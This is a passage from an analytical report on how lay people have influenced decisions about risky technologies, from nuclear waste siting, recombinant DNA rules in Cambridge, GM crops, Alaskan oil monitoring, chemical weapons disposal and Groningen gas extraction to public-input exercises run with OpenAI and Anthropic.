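Five countries, with at most one chosen site each, are too few to separate the effects statistically. Still, Finland had the strongest veto and the least argument about engineering, so a right to refuse evidently doesn't produce technical scrutiny by itself. Outsiders pressed the engineers only in Belgium and Sweden, which had both paid for experts the developer did not choose.

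Access to expertise also has limits when a community has no veto. In one of COWAM 2's case studies, the local information committee at Bure in eastern France hired an American institute to check the national waste agency's research. The committee could show where the research was thin, but it could not refuse the project. Construction there has not begun, and the project still faces opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A 1.9-billion-year-old bedrock* (2026).

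Extra time can help either side. Belgian volunteers used two more years to finish their design. In Cumbria, long delays have left residents still without a decision, and the waste will stay at Sellafield for most of this century regardless of their views.

### Consent or purchase?

The voluntary approach was meant to find willing communities anywhere, but most of those it found already had nuclear plants. Ignace is an exception, but it is small and remote and had lost much of its older industry. This raises the suspicion that agencies still direct waste to the communities least able to object, even though they now ask for consent.

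The argument is that consent justifies imposing a risk on people only if they could reasonably have refused. A town with falling employment and a school about to close has much more to lose by refusing than a prosperous suburb. An agency that offers the same sum everywhere will therefore get consent from the poorer place, even if the rock there is no better and the residents are just as afraid. The suburb that used most of the electricity never has to consider taking the waste. Nobody has forced the town, and every vote may have been honest, but the waste still ends up in the poorer place, as it would have if a minister had sent it there.

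Dependence on the industry also makes this worse, even in towns that are not poor. Eurajoki has about 9,000 people, and many of them work at the power plant or the waste facility. The companies that pay their wages also pay taxes to the council, and someone who opposes the repository may lose friends or a job. The waste is also already in town. Bergmans (2016), in *The catch 22 of nuclear communities*, asks how such places can have any real democracy over technology "if opting out is not an option". Residents who would rather have the fuel 400 metres underground than in a building by the shore are making a reasonable choice between the two options they have, which doesn't mean they are enthusiastic about the repository.

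CARL's researchers call this attitude "pragmatic acceptance". They found that it depends on conditions such as benefits and a feeling of having some choice, and that it can disappear.

The usual reply is that benefits are fair compensation. The whole country used the electricity, while one town takes on traffic, building work, a possible fall in house prices and a small risk for a very long time. Not compensating the town would hardly be more ethical. Forbidding poor towns to accept would also be condescending, since they would stay poor and lose an offer they had judged worth taking. People accept money for unpleasant or risky work, and few would call their wages a bribe.

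Compensation in this sense can be measured. For Dessel's fund, consultants compared local quality of life with and without the repository and used the difference to justify payment, according to TML's *Value determination of a local development fund in Dessel*. A sum calculated this way depends on the harm, so it shouldn't go up because residents are desperate or a vote looks close.

Compensation works well for disturbance that people can see and price. It works less well for the risk of a leak in the distant future, because the money goes to people alive now and most of those who would suffer can't consent. The agency is also in an awkward position because it pays people for a risk while telling them the repository is safe.

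Sweden's nuclear companies partly addressed the suspicion of bribery. Before SKB chose between Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the companies agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did *not* get the repository. Östhammar won, so it was due the smaller share. Money still played a part in the decision, because the host would get the jobs and both municipalities had to stay in the competition to qualify. But the scheme made the investment look less like a price for accepting the waste, because it weakened the link between hosting and being paid.

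### What evidence would tell them apart?

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss area whether they would accept a repository, and 50.8% said yes. When they added an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, support fell to 24.6%. Raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind. Some people had apparently been willing to accept the repository out of duty but not for money. The finding is evidence against the idea that money simply buys agreement, at least in a fairly prosperous place and in answer to a survey question. A similar study in a struggling town could have a different result. If support there rose steeply with the sum offered, especially among the poorest residents, that would suggest that the money was buying agreement.

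Refusals are also useful, because an agency would have a harder time showing that poor communities were free to decline its offers if none ever did. In January 2020, members of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation in Ontario voted by 1,058 to 170 against a repository for lower-level radioactive waste on their territory, turning down a package reportedly worth C$150 million. The power company had promised not to build without their agreement, and it dropped the plan. The community could evidently afford to refuse, or decided to refuse anyway.

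Canada's recent votes on hosting nuclear waste allow a rough comparison of prices. South Bruce, a farming municipality of about 6,000 people and one of two finalists for the repository in 2024, backed it in a referendum with only 51.2% of the vote.

| | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement | C$170 million | C$418 million |
| Period | about 80 years | 138 years |
| Per resident per year | about C$1,770 | about C$500 |
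| Votes in favour | 77% | 51.2% |

Ignace was offered much more money per person than the other town and said yes by a much larger majority, as the purchase theory would predict. But Ignace is also further from its proposed site, has fewer farms to worry about and needs new residents to survive. Comparing only two towns can't separate these explanations. Surveys of the same residents before and after the sums became known would help show whether they changed their minds.

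It also helps to compare a paid community with unpaid neighbours who face similar risks. If the neighbours object while the paid community agrees, money may be the reason, though the two often also differ in jobs and familiarity with the nuclear industry. When Cumbria's county councillors and Copeland's disagreed in 2013, Copeland had already depended economically on Sellafield for two generations.

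The order in which negotiators discuss safety and money also matters, and meeting minutes would record it. In Dessel, working groups on safety and design met from the beginning and had a budget for second opinions, and the council set conditions on the building as well as the benefits. That looks like consent, though the town's choice was limited because it already had the waste. Negotiators who agree on a payment before consulting a geologist have probably been bought, even if the geologist then finds nothing wrong.

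The strictest test is whether a community can still refuse after it has begun to rely on the money. If payments stop on the day it withdraws, it has more to lose by refusing at each later vote. Wabigoon Lake has reserved the right to say no after its own assessment, but by then its members may have relied on jobs and income from the project for years.

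## What did lay people change in genetic engineering, oil, gas and chemical weapons?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to suspend some of their most advanced biology research for seven months while a board of residents considered whether it was safe enough. The city managed this even though a laboratory can be built almost anywhere, which should give its neighbours less bargaining power than people who live above rock suitable for storing waste. The Cambridge case is the closest precedent for lay judgement on frontier AI, because the researchers disagreed about the danger and nobody could yet measure it.

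### A moratorium on Harvard and MIT

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put such DNA into bacteria, and some worried that an altered strain might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group of them called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, then wrote safety guidelines that sorted laboratories into four levels. A P3 laboratory, the second strictest, needed controlled entry and low air pressure to keep microbes in. P4 added airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste.

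In February 1976 Harvard held a public meeting about its plan to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university announced the meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and that few people came. But several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and scientists who shared their concern invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June a weekly paper put the story on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years over parking and expansion, called public hearings. *Hypothetical Risk* (MIT, 1976) records that he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because he and most people in the room did not know what the abbreviations meant.

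On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended by three months and then by 30 days. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted a much wider ban, objected in *Current Opinion* (1976) that less strictly contained experiments could continue and that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

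The universities agreed to the pause, but any that refused would have risked a ban, because Massachusetts cities could prohibit activities that threatened public health.

### How did the residents question the scientists?

In August the city manager, James Sullivan, appointed nine people to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He explained in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He had also rejected a panel of biologists because biologists were themselves divided, and it would be hard to find any without a fixed view.

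The board's members included a nun who worked at a hospital, a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. They were better connected than a random sample of Cambridge residents, but none did the research in question. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first and gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

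The board had to say whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health, so it could recommend against it. It could also hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for their safety committee reports and laboratory plans.

Over more than four months, the board heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials as well as laboratory technicians (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*). It worked much like a jury, listening to both sides. Sheldon Krimsky, a member who was associate director of a policy programme at Tufts University, wrote afterwards that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory or broad extrapolation from a few results rather than on hard data. Some members also doubted that test results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

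Members could ask whether and how a claim had been tested without a biology degree, but they had to know which claims to question, and disagreement among scientists helped them with that. Park and Thacher, who were on the critics' side, credit the dissenting scientists and technicians with much of the board's willingness to challenge Harvard and NIH. The board would have found this much harder if it had heard only from Harvard.

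### What did the board add?

In January 1977 the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead and lost, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. On 7 February all nine councillors, Vellucci included, voted for the board's version. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required the following:

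- P3 experiments had to use bacteria of a weakened type called EK2, which rarely survive outside a laboratory.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff and test their bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include someone from the community with no ties to the institution.
- Institutions had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
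- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories.

The ordinance banned anything that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close the laboratory.

Time's *Doomsday* called these standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, but scientists who had to work under them disagreed. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his university that the city had forbidden experiments NIH allowed. Matthew Meselson of Harvard supported the research and praised the board, but thought its EK2 rule was strict enough for P4 experiments.

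Daniel Hayes, who had taken over as chairman, said the board had collected the safeguards from other groups' reports, and Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* traces the EK2 rule to a study at the University of Michigan. The board reviewed precautions that some experts had already proposed and NIH had not required, and decided that Cambridge should have them even if they slowed the work down. Lay people are well placed to judge whether extra precautions are worth a delay.

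The board's influence is also unusually easy to see, because the NIH guidelines show what rules the universities would otherwise have followed. But the board may have helped Harvard get its laboratory, even though Harvard had not wanted to consult residents. Five of the nine councillors had voted for the moratorium, and some of them might have supported a longer ban without a calm report from residents.

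A critic could call this co-optation, and Park and Thacher made roughly that complaint. The board's instructions limited it to public health, so it could not recommend anything about who would profit from genetic engineering or what people would use it for, and the city got a settlement that ended most of the protest. But George Wald, the best-known scientific opponent, said the board had "exercised sober judgement", and opponents kept the right to continue fighting.

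### Did the rules last?

A 1978 measure unintentionally repealed the ordinance, and by 1979 the city committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. Biogen, a genetic engineering firm, revived the rules. It wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT and preferred a settled law to an argument in each new town. It accepted monitoring, inspections and fees but refused a new public permit review every year, and the revised ordinance of 1981 required an annual inspection instead.

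About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The rules did not drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT probably attracted more firms than any ordinance could.

Some research did move. Before Biogen settled in Cambridge, its co-founder Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took important gene-cloning experiments to a British government laboratory to avoid delay. Councillor Barbara Ackermann had predicted that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. A city can make rules only for its own territory. This weakness is more serious with AI, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

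Recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis, in Cambridge or elsewhere, so the extra safeguards may have prevented nothing. That doesn't make them a mistake, because in 1977 neither the board nor the scientists had decades of safe experiments to go by.

### Britain's debate about engineered crops

In 2003 the British government held a much larger exercise, called "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Its official purpose was to inform the government's decision by reporting what people thought, particularly "at the grass roots level" (Gaskell, 2004, *Science policy and society*), and the participants had no other power.

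McCarthy reported at the time that the organisers of Britain's public debate on GM crops had counted 675 public meetings and more than 36,000 written responses in six weeks. The meetings were local and informal, and other estimates start at 400. Over half of the people who filled in the feedback form never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The official report found general unease, little support for early commercial growing, and widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), the report also recorded a suspicion that the debate was "only a camouflage" for a decision ministers had already made. A similar suspicion later led French protesters to disrupt a national debate on nanotechnology.

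Supporters of GM crops rejected the result. CropGen, an industry-funded lobby group, denied that the exercise had been a public debate (GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* collects the reactions). Their objection was reasonable, because anyone could fill in a form, campaign groups urged their supporters to do so, and people without strong opinions about GM crops were unlikely to attend a meeting.

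The organisers had partly foreseen this. According to Open University material on the debate, they set up ten small groups of people who had not been involved in the controversy, and each group met at the start of the debate and again at the end. These people were less hostile at first than the volunteers at public meetings, but they too became more worried about the risks as they learned more.

An independent evaluation team led by Nick Pidgeon then commissioned a survey of 1,363 people. It found that 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). This was well below the figures from the forms, although the questions were not identical. On the details, Ipsos' *GM Food* shows a public that was cautious and undecided:

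| View | Share of the survey |
|---|---|
| Too little is known about the long-term effects on health | 85% |
| Organisations separate from government should regulate GM food | 79% |
| GM crops could benefit people in developing countries | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment | 44% |

The forms therefore exaggerated how many people wanted GM crops banned forever, but they correctly showed that most people did not want to go ahead yet. A government that cared only about numbers could have dismissed the debate, but both sources offered the same information about which reassurances people lacked.

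In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would judge GM crops case by case rather than ban or approve them all. It opposed commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in large field trials, and approved one variety of GM maize in principle, subject to conditions. Bayer, the company behind the maize, gave it up a few weeks later and said the conditions made it uneconomic.

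Britain therefore had no commercial GM crops in the years after the debate, but the government's choices matched the field trials crop by crop. It rejected beet and rape, which had left fewer wild plants and insects in the fields, and approved maize, which had left more. If the public debate had decided the matter, the government would probably have rejected the maize too. Public opinion probably had more effect through the shops, since supermarkets had started removing GM ingredients years before the first public meeting.

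Ministers responded to the GM debate, but little else can be traced to it. The evaluators thought the government was partly to blame for the cynicism it met. *Debates on GM criticised*, from GMWatch, reports their view that many of the government's statements and actions around that time could have made the debate less credible. The evaluators also found the final report rushed.

### Watching the oil industry with its own money

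In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress later identified complacency among companies and regulators as a root cause. Alaskans who fished for a living had warned of a large spill for years but had no regular way to make the industry listen.

The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council, which they helped to set up that year, is a permanent body. Its members are towns, Alaska Native organisations, and fishing, tourism and environmental groups in the area affected by the spill, and they choose directors to represent them. The council monitors the tankers and the oil terminal at Valdez on behalf of the people another spill would harm.

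The oil industry funds the council under a contract signed on 8 February 1990 with Alyeska, the consortium that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and its terminal. According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the contract guarantees the council "absolute independence" from the company, access to its facilities, and money every year. It lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline. Six months after the signing, the federal Oil Pollution Act made a citizens' council compulsory and required Alyeska to fund it. The contract and the act are similar because many of the same people had worked on both, according to PWSRCAC's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990*.

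If Alyeska stopped paying the council, it would break both a contract and a federal law, which makes the money much harder to use as a threat. The company still has some leverage because the two sides must agree on amounts from time to time. The US Coast Guard must also regularly certify that the council is doing its job.

The council's actions are better evidence of its independence than the wording of its contract. In 2008 it joined its sister council in Cook Inlet in filing a brief to the US Supreme Court against Exxon, a part-owner of Alyeska, in the long dispute over damages from the spill (PWSRCAC and CIRCAC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2008)). Since 1993 it has also run its own tests for oil in mussels and sediment from the Sound, a programme with a budget of about $150,000 in the 2025 financial year. Like the Swedish groups that examined the copper canisters, it could criticise the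 industry that funded it.

The council's achievements include ice-detection radar. The Exxon Valdez had left its normal shipping lane to avoid icebergs when it ran aground. The council pressed for equipment that would show ships where the ice was, and worked with Alyeska, the Coast Guard and others to get a radar installed near Bligh Reef in 2002. It also campaigned for more powerful tugs to escort loaded tankers. The council can't take all the credit for either improvement, because regulators also wanted safer shipping. Congress required the double hulls that tankers now have.

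The council can only advise. Under federal law it cannot sue anyone except to enforce its contracts, according to PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, and it has never had the power to stop the flow of oil. But unlike a panel that meets for four weekends, it can closely read each spill plan the company writes, with paid staff who remember what the company promised in the last one.

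### Chemical weapons in Colorado and Kentucky

During the Cold War the United States stored tens of thousands of tons of nerve and mustard agent at depots around the country. In the 1980s the Army decided to burn it. People near the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky feared the incinerator's emissions and began to organise. They wanted the Army to destroy the weapons, some of which were leaking, without burning them.

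In 1994, a Kentucky statute created a citizens' commission of nine members appointed by the governor. Congress took the decisive step two years later, when it set up a programme, now called Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives, to test at least two alternatives to incineration. The National Academies found that local opposition, which Kentucky's members of Congress took up, "played a key role" in the programme's creation. A later law withheld money for a disposal plant at Blue Grass until the Defense Department had demonstrated six alternatives, according to the encyclopedia entry *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives*.

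In 1997 the programme began a series of meetings called the Dialogue, in which residents from the depot areas, activists, state regulators and military officials jointly worked out the criteria a technology would have to meet. A small team of citizen members, with its own technical consultant, followed the evaluation of the companies' proposals, including confidential parts. In Kentucky a broader board joined the commission in 2003. The board had 21 voting members, generally took positions by consensus and used independent facilitators.

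The Defense Department chose neutralisation for Pueblo in Colorado and for Blue Grass. Workers mixed the agent with hot water or a caustic solution to break it down into a much less toxic liquid, and at Pueblo bacteria then consumed what was left. According to a fact sheet from PEO ACWA, the office in charge, Pueblo destroyed more than 2,613 US tons of mustard agent and finished on 22 June 2023, and Blue Grass destroyed the last weapon in the American stockpile on 7 July. Both sites also used detonation chambers for some of the munitions.

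Pressure from the campaign outside the Dialogue explains why alternatives to incineration were considered at all. The Army had preferred incineration for more than a decade, and Congress ordered the tests in 1996, before the Dialogue had met. The Dialogue could then affect which alternatives passed, and it gave residents a reason to trust the results. Irene Kornelly, who sat on Colorado's citizens' commission, said in *Presentation to 20th Conference of States Parties* (Kornelly, 2015) that the programme "provided communities a choice".

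Other depots offer a rough comparison. People near Anniston, Alabama, and Umatilla, Oregon, also objected to incineration, and their areas also had representatives in the Dialogue. The Army burned the weapons there anyway. It had started building those incinerators by the time the Dialogue began, and Congress had not cut off their funding. Taking part in the same discussions thus led to different results, depending on whether the Army could still go ahead without the residents' agreement.

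Participants in the Dialogue were also free to keep opposing incinerators. The Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition based in Kentucky, took part and also went to court against incinerators elsewhere.

The sites with incinerators had finished by early 2012, but Pueblo and Blue Grass, which used neutralisation, took eleven years longer. The United States missed its deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Colorado Public Radio's *How the U.S. Is Violating an International Chemical Weapons Treaty* lists the change of method at the two sites as one of the causes. Residents also lived beside the weapons for another decade, which was itself a risk. A closing statement by the treaty's watchdog, OPCW (2023), says that workers destroyed the weapons at both sites without injury to themselves or the community. That is a good record, but it doesn't show that incinerators would have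 done worse. The residents clearly changed the decision, but it is much less clear that they were safer as a result.

Relations with the Army did improve. A chronology in the National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) describes a severe loss of trust, followed by "critical trust", in which the community expected a real part in decisions about the plant's design and monitoring and kept checking what officials told it.

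### Groningen talked about the damage

The Groningen gas field in the north of the Netherlands earned the Dutch state hundreds of billions of euros, but extracting the gas made the ground settle and shake. In August 2012 an earthquake near the village of Huizinge damaged many houses. Siegbert van der Velde, who then ran the regional environmental federation, says in Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur's *Gemiste kans of te grote verwachtingen* (2022) that people took the problem seriously only after this earthquake. The following January the mining regulator advised the government to reduce extraction as quickly as possible, but NAM, the company extracting the gas, took out more in 2013 than it had for decades.

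In March 2014 a "dialogue table" opened in the province to help restore trust. Residents' associations, local and national authorities, the environmental federation, other civic organisations and NAM took part. Jacques Wallage, a former mayor of Groningen, set it up with Pieter van Geel. Wallage later told a parliamentary inquiry that politicians perhaps could not manage alone and needed the public to contribute (Tweede Kamer's *Openbaar verhoor Wallage* (2022)).

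The table dealt mainly with the consequences of extraction, such as repairs, stronger buildings and the quality of life in the villages. The minister of economic affairs decided how much gas NAM could extract, which determined the number of earthquakes. Participants could discuss that decision but not block it, and the minister did not have to follow their advice.

In February 2014, before the table first met, Reinette Klever, a member of parliament for the right-wing Party for Freedom, called it a very expensive tea party with hardly any citizens at it (Klever (2014), in *Motie van het lid Klever*). In October she proposed giving its annual cost of €620,000 to people with damaged houses. As an opposition politician she had a motive to criticise the table, but the independent evaluation of June 2015 supported some of her criticism. Stoker and Winter (2015), in *Dialoogtafel*, found weak links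 between the members and the people they were supposed to represent, and confusion about what the table was for.

The evaluators were more positive overall, concluding that the table had achieved things that probably would not have happened without it. Nearly all the members wanted to continue. The evaluators also warned that if a successor were purely advisory, officials might welcome its advice politely and then do little with it. They recommended making the government's coordinator for Groningen take direction from the table and answer to it.

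By the end of 2015 a new body, the Gasberaad, had replaced the table. The Groninger Bodem Beweging, an association of people with earthquake damage, did not take part, and members of parliament asked the minister how that would affect residents' trust (Tweede Kamer). By then, Wallage had criticised the government in a newspaper interview.

Meanwhile, the association and dozens of others, including residents and local authorities, had challenged the minister's January 2015 extraction decision in court. In November the country's highest administrative court annulled the decision and limited extraction to 27 billion cubic metres for the year, with an allowance for a cold winter. The ruling sped up reductions that the minister had already begun under pressure from regulators and parliament, but the court had the power to order a lower limit, which the table could only request.

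The parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2023. Its main conclusion, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry*, was that the interests of the people of Groningen had been "structurally ignored", with disastrous consequences, and that the country owed them a debt of honour. This judgement covers decades of gas extraction, and the table was only a small part of that history. But the table existed to give residents a voice while the problem was at its worst, and the inquiry found no period in which their interests had come before gas extraction. Extraction ended in October 2023, more than a decade after the Huizinge earthquake.

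The Groningen table comes close to co-optation, except that opposition did not weaken. People who had lost patience with the talks still could, and did, sue, protest and speak to journalists.

### Which powers did the successful cases share?

| Case | Could anyone stop or delay the project? | Did participants have their own experts or data? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Yes, the city council | Yes, consultants and laboratory plans | Stricter safety rules |
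| "GM Nation?" | Only the government that ran the debate | No | Little that came from the debate |
| Prince William Sound | No | Yes, paid staff and monitoring | Better tanker safety |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, Congress, by withholding money | Yes, a technical team | A different method of disposal |
| Groningen | The minister, and later the courts | Few | Help with damage, little effect on extraction |

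The Cambridge and chemical weapons cases have the most in common. In both, someone other than the developer could hold up the work, and the work at issue waited while lay people examined it. Delay weakened the developers' position, because Harvard, MIT and the Army could not continue without an answer. NAM kept pumping gas during the talks, so it lost nothing if they dragged on.

The review board in Cambridge could only make recommendations, and the Dialogue could not withhold money. Both had influence because elected politicians were already prepared to act against the developer and wanted to know what to demand. By contrast, British ministers had no such dispute with the biotechnology companies, and the Dutch state was earning money from the gas.

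The Prince William Sound case shows that a group can improve safety without the power to stop a project if it has secure funding, access to the site and many years to use them. The improvements were also ones an oil company could afford, and none required the company to ship less oil.

Having their own expertise helped lay groups in all three of the more successful cases, though five cases are too few to establish that it was essential. It probably helped most in turning a general fear into a specific demand. The council and Congress could put "use EK2 bacteria" and "neutralise it" into law, and inspectors could later check compliance. The people who filled in 36,000 British forms mostly asked for caution, and ministers could claim to be cautious whatever they decided.

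## What has public input changed at AI companies?

Harvard waited for the residents of Cambridge because the city council could have banned its experiments. No town council can delay a training run in the same way, so AI companies that ask the public for advice do so voluntarily and on their own terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all run or sponsored such exercises, usually online and often with about a thousand people. Most were about how a chatbot should answer questions, but one of the first was about risk.

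### A thousand Americans rank the risks of AI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works with AI companies and governments on public participation, recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans matched to the census on age, gender, income and region. Participants were asked to complete a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" with something they wanted to ensure. They chose between two possible endings at a time and could also submit their own for others to vote on.

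OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience". According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), this meant the company would join a discussion with some participants, consider the results and respond to them, but it did not promise to change anything.

CIP wrote 92 of the 136 endings in the final pool and participants wrote 44, but the top five all came from participants. The top-ranked ending was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is dangerous. Sufficient regulation ranked second, and a call to abolish regulations and let the technology "run wild" ranked last.

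CIP wanted to find out which risks AI companies should build tests for, but participants cared more about who would be in charge. When CIP sorted the endings into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, and misuse ranked highest among the specific risks. CIP therefore recommended that, besides building new tests, companies monitor models after release, show that they enforce their own usage rules, and share data on how people use their products.

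Six participants then met OpenAI. One of them, who used ChatGPT every day, compared it to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes. She said she could see herself "falling into that same trap" with her thinking.

In a short written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough testing and listed work already under way, including a network of outside testers and a grant programme. It said it was committed to research in line with the recommendations, but named no new test and set no date.

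In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. By then the company was facing lawsuits and press reports about users in mental distress, which are a much more likely cause than a survey from two years earlier. The survey's participants had also worried mostly about losing the ability to think for themselves, which is a different kind of reliance.

### The statement nobody could vote on

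Before people voted, CIP's moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that "we could not action on". Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

CIP had reasons for this. It had set the criteria in advance and was looking for measurable risks, and the statement does not complete the sentence participants were given. OpenAI did not remove the statement either.

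But the moderators kept the call to let AI "run wild", which asked for an end to regulation. OpenAI could drop its own disclaimers, but it cannot repeal a country's laws, whereas it can stop developing AI. The vote could therefore show how few people wanted no rules, but not how many wanted no AI. A score for the removed statement would have been informative even if OpenAI did not intend to act on it, and a very low score would have helped the company.

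### How votes became training rules at Anthropic

Later in 2023, CIP and Anthropic went further with an experiment that used the public's answers to train a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a written set of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares two possible responses, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns to produce more responses like it. Changing the principles should therefore change how the model behaves.

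In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe writing a constitution from public votes. They recruited 1,002 American adults, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. They could add their own statements after casting at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

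The researchers wrote 21 statements to get the voting started, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates and unusable submissions, as well as requests that training on principles could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, which became a constitution in four steps:

1. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
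2. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other.
3. They took the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
4. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

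Multiplying the two groups' approval rates protects the smaller group by giving its rate as much weight as the larger group's. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 98% of the large group and 70% of the small one like a statement, it has the support of about 92% of all participants, but it scores 0.686 and is excluded. A statement that 86% of the large group and 85% of the small one like has less support overall, but it scores 0.731 and is included.

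*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because principles most participants chose would govern the model for everyone, including users who rejected some of them. The scoring method answers part of this objection, because a majority in only one group was not enough, but it does not help someone who disagreed with both groups. Any constitution that applies to all users has the same problem, and a company's own staff are a much smaller electorate than the 1,002 participants.

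The researchers chose 95 ideas more for convenience than for democratic reasons. They wanted the public's constitution to be about as long as Anthropic's so that training would work and they could compare the results. They acknowledge that another cut-off was possible.

### What differed in the public's model?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and the other written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also mostly described what the model should do, while Anthropic's put more emphasis on what the model should avoid.

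The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, race, religion and disability. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful and rated Anthropic's slightly more harmless, though that difference was barely statistically significant.

Some answers changed noticeably. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with Anthropic's constitution declined to answer, while the model with the public's constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real. The public's model was also more likely to refuse political questions. Both behaviors fit a constitution that values objectivity. But the researchers could not directly measure how closely a model followed its principles, and they chose some of their example questions to bring out differences.

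The votes thus influenced a model, which cannot be said of CIP's survey for OpenAI, but Anthropic built this model for research. The only documented effect on a product is small. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. This is a convincing case of influence because the earlier constitution lacked the principle and Anthropic itself credited the experiment. However, the change required very little sacrifice from Anthropic, and hardly anyone would have argued against it.

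In January 2026 Anthropic published an entirely new constitution for Claude, a long document that explains the model's values in prose. The company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments but did not hold a public vote like the one in 2023. It already knew how to run such a vote and had found that the resulting model worked about as well, so technical difficulty alone does not explain the decision.

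### OpenAI compares its rules with public opinion

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said from the start that the results would not bind the company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, notes that the experiments had trouble with changing public opinion, biased selection of participants and combining views on divisive questions. It concludes that attempts to make AI alignment more democratic do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted".

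The grants led OpenAI to gather more public input itself. In February 2025, OpenAI said pilot studies with around 1,000 people had "directly informed some modifications" to its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Another study that August was better documented.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each one and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose requests that touched on matters of opinion, such as politics, fairness or sexual content. It generated three of the four answers to represent different views of a good reply, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

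OpenAI then had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time on average. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, ranking them at random would produce about 50%. The company had also trained GPT-5 on data about human preferences, and it admits that this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. A model with that training will agree with people fairly often whatever rules it is given, so the figure measures agreement with OpenAI's model as much as with its rules.

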